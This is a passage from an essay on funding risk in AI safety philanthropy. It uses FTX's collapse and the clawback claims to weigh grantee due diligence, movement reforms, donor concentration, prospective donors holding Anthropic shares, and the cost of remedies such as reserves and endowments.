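| Payments stop, but the estate claims nothing | $400,000 | $60,000 | 6.7 months |
| The organisation settles on Lightcone's terms | $122,000 | $60,000 | 2 months |
| It settles and cuts its spending by 30% at once | $122,000 | $30,000 | 4 months |
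| It settles, but had already hired $20,000 a month of extra staff in expectation of a larger grant | $122,000 | $80,000 | 1.5 months |
| The estate collects the full $480,000 | None, with $80,000 still owing | $60,000 | Immediately |

Without a claim, the reserves last longer than four months because the other donors keep giving. The settlement cuts that time by more than two-thirds. An organisation with two months of reserves left could spend six weeks waiting for Open Philanthropy to reply.

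A settlement may come a year or more after the collapse, but until then a cautious board cannot freely spend money that it may owe. If it set aside enough to cover the whole claim, it could not pay the next month's salaries in full.

If the failed donor had supplied only 20% of the budget, the estate could claim $160,000. The organisation could repay all of it and still have $240,000, which would cover a shortfall of $20,000 a month for a year. In this example, greater dependence triples both the shortfall and the claim, but the reserves that have to cover them stay the same.

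### What could checks on the donor have found?

FTX had raised about $2 billion from outside investors, including Sequoia, Tiger Global and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. These investors had far more money and expertise to check FTX's accounts than any grantee did, but they missed the fraud. Ridge Barker, a lawyer at the firm Withers, told Bloomberg that nonprofits and academics "just don't have the resources" to do better.

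Critics of effective altruism pointed to warning signs such as FTX's base in the Bahamas, its young founders and its huge profits. Jeff Kaufman (2022), in *If Professional Investors Missed This*, replied that these were reasons for scrutiny but weak evidence of fraud, because plenty of honest cryptocurrency companies had the same features.

The comparison with investors has limits, though. Investors were competing for a popular company, and a fund that asked too many questions might have lost the deal. Grantees had less reason to hurry, and some leaders of the movement had known Bankman-Fried for years. An investment fund also expects some of its companies to fail, so it spreads its money among them. A charity that gets 60% of its income from one donor is taking a much greater risk, so it has more reason to be careful, even if it is less able to investigate the donor.

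At least two organisations turned down grants from the Future Fund. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, declined $7.5 million after it began checking the fund in July 2022. MITRE, an American research organisation, declined $485,000 for work on defence against biological weapons. Neither told Bloomberg why, so their decisions do not prove that ordinary checks could have uncovered the fraud.

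Grantees could learn some useful facts without investigating. Bloomberg reported that in May 2022 the health charity 1Day Sooner received a $25,000 Future Fund grant from a company called North Dimension. North Dimension's bank accounts also took FTX customers' deposits. The charity could not have known about the deposits, but any grantee could ask why an unfamiliar company was paying a foundation's grant.

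A grantee could also have asked whether the money for its grant was already in the foundation's own account. An honest answer would have revealed that the fund depended on Bankman-Fried's companies, without revealing any crime. That dependence would have been enough reason to delay hiring until the money arrived.

### Inquiries and reforms

Effective Ventures made the most extensive reforms. Before the collapse, its two charities housed about a dozen projects but had no chief executives, and their only in-house lawyer had started in July 2022. They then hired chief executives, lawyers and experienced finance staff. Every existing board member eventually left, and some were not replaced.

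The charities also began background checks on anyone who gave, or seemed likely to give, more than a set amount. Robinson wrote that they had made their reforms before the British regulator reported, and that the regulator had found no major problems in practice. As their final reform, the charities spun off their projects as separate organisations and shut down.

The donor checks would catch someone with a criminal record or a history of lawsuits, but they probably would not have caught Bankman-Fried in early 2022, when he was a celebrated businessman. Background checks also don't measure how well a charity would cope if an honest donor ran out of money.

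In a smaller project that took about two person-months, *Project on organizational reforms in EA*, Wise, Gooen and Donald (2023) looked at reforms across the movement. They interviewed about 20 people and advised organisations on boards and conflicts of interest. They found few reforms that everyone supported. A wider range of donors seemed more clearly beneficial, but they judged it "less tractable", meaning nobody knew an easy way to bring it about.

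Wise and colleagues also wanted a comprehensive investigation into the movement's links with FTX, but knew of nobody conducting one. The law firm Mintz had investigated only Effective Ventures. In *Why hasn't EA done an SBF investigation and postmortem?*, Rob Bensinger (2024) complained that some leaders seemed to hope people would forget about Bankman-Fried. Rebecca Kagan, a former board member of Effective Ventures' American charity, said she had resigned in protest, partly over resistance to an investigation.

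The July 2024 essay *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF* argued that an outside investigator could protect confidential sources and still publish the main lessons. It pointed to warnings about Bankman-Fried in a private chat channel for the movement's leaders. In October 2024, Robinson wrote that Effective Ventures planned no further investigations.

The critics are right that an organisation's inquiry into its own legal exposure cannot establish who at other organisations heard warnings and what they did about them. Legal risk was a reasonable excuse for silence while the estate could still sue, but that excuse weakened after the charities settled. An inquiry would be less useful for understanding the field's dependence on one funder, because the main facts about its donors are already public.

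### How concentrated is the money now?

In 2024 Open Philanthropy gave $63.6 million of the $111.2 million that McAleese counted. Its real share was probably about 60%, because it also supplied a quarter of the National Science Foundation's programme and part of the Long-Term Future Fund's budget. The count leaves out the AI companies' own safety teams. Adding McAleese's estimate of $32 million for those would reduce the share to a little under half.

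Coefficient Giving still appears dominant, though more recent figures are less complete. Granted AI, a directory of grants, lists $14 million to $28 million for the main 2026 round of Tallinn's fund, across all its causes. Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research alone is larger, at $36 million.

Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. AI safety as a field still relies too heavily on one, though individual charities may have learned the lesson. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said in July 2026 that the organisation might grow a lot but that he did not expect it to be overwhelmingly dominant. Whether he is right depends largely on the new donors made rich by Anthropic's flotation.

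### Donors with Anthropic shares

Anthropic's seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the flotation price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation Pollard gives. Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees may give too, and the company matches their gifts of shares with more shares. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the flotations of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

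Much of this money may go to health, poverty or animal welfare, so these sums are not forecasts of AI safety funding. But even 1% of the founders' $112 billion, given to AI safety over ten years, would come to about $112 million a year, as much as all the grants McAleese counted for 2024.

As with FTX, this wealth depends on one asset. If Anthropic's share price halved, the same 1% would provide $56 million a year. Having many donors would not help much, because they would all lose money at the same time. Some of the older donors are exposed too. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit, and Tallinn was also an early investor.

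Donations from Anthropic's employees differ from FTX's grants in important ways. Nobody has suggested that the employees bought their shares with stolen money. The shares trade on a public market, so a charity can sell them and hold something safer, whereas a Future Fund grantee had no way to protect money that had been promised but not paid. One man is also more likely to lose interest than thousands of potential donors are to lose interest at the same time. If an employee gives away their own shares and Anthropic later fails, Anthropic's creditors would normally have no claim on the gift.

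Charities could still repeat the mistake of spending money before they receive it. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and Pollard found nonprofits already preparing to expand. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has secured investment for a larger supply of mobile phones. That is a modest risk because the phones would be useful anyway, but hiring permanent researchers before anyone has made a grant would be riskier.

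### What the remedies would cost

If a donor pays a three-year grant on the first day, a later fall in the donor's wealth does not affect the grant. The donor gives up the chance to stop if the work goes badly, and loses whatever the money would have earned. If the donor is fraudulent, though, advance payment also increases the sum a bankruptcy estate can reclaim. Advance payment would suit gifts of Anthropic shares, provided the charity sold them promptly. The charity would miss any later rise in their price, as the FTX estate did, but it could be sure of paying its staff.

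Larger reserves protect an organisation against both losing income and having to return past grants. In the budget above, an organisation with twelve months of reserves could repay the full $480,000 and still have a year to find new donors. The extra eight months of reserves would cost $800,000, two-thirds of a year's research. Judging by the field's 2024 funding, about $74 million would sit unspent if every organisation did this. Donors who think the next few years are critical for AI may reasonably object to holding that money back from research.

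Capping any one donor's share of income loses an organisation little money if other donors are willing to replace it, but a great deal if they aren't. Suppose every AI safety group had refused to take more than 40% of its income from Open Philanthropy in 2024. Other donors gave $47.6 million, so Open Philanthropy could have added at most about $32 million. The field would have lost another $32 million, as much as the Future Fund promised it in total. A cap makes more sense as a target that an organisation moves towards as it finds new donors.

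Those donors are hard to find in large numbers. McAleese estimates that Giving What We Can's 8,000 members gave about $1 million a year to AI safety. *What might FTX mean for effective giving and EA funding*, by the head of a group that recruits small donors, argues that such groups also find rich ones. Tallinn's fund has promised to match outside donations to its grantees, sometimes with $2 for every $1. This gives smaller donors a reason to contribute, but the matching money still comes from a large donor.

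Public money does not depend directly on the price of technology shares, but it is slow and comes with restrictions. The National Science Foundation's $20 million programme had its first deadline in May 2023, six months after FTX failed. Only American universities and nonprofits could apply, so independent researchers could not use it to replace lost grants. A later government may also have other priorities.

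An endowment protects an organisation for the longest time but needs the most money at the start. Karnofsky calculated that with returns of 5% a year after inflation, a fund can spend about 8% of its initial capital each year for 20 years, or 5.5% for 50 years. An organisation that spends $1.2 million a year would therefore need about $15 million to last 20 years or $22 million to last 50. The Future Fund's entire AI safety budget in 2022 could have endowed one or two such organisations.

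The founders' pledge has changed that calculation. A fund of about $2 billion, less than 2% of $112 billion, would pay for the whole field at its 2024 level for 50 years. The fund would have to sell its Anthropic shares to avoid recreating the dependence it was meant to end. It would also need trustees who could stop paying for work that was no longer useful, since an organisation with guaranteed income has less reason to change. A fund that spent its capital over 20 years would cost about $1.4 billion and leave less money for a distant future in which the problems of AI safety may be very different.
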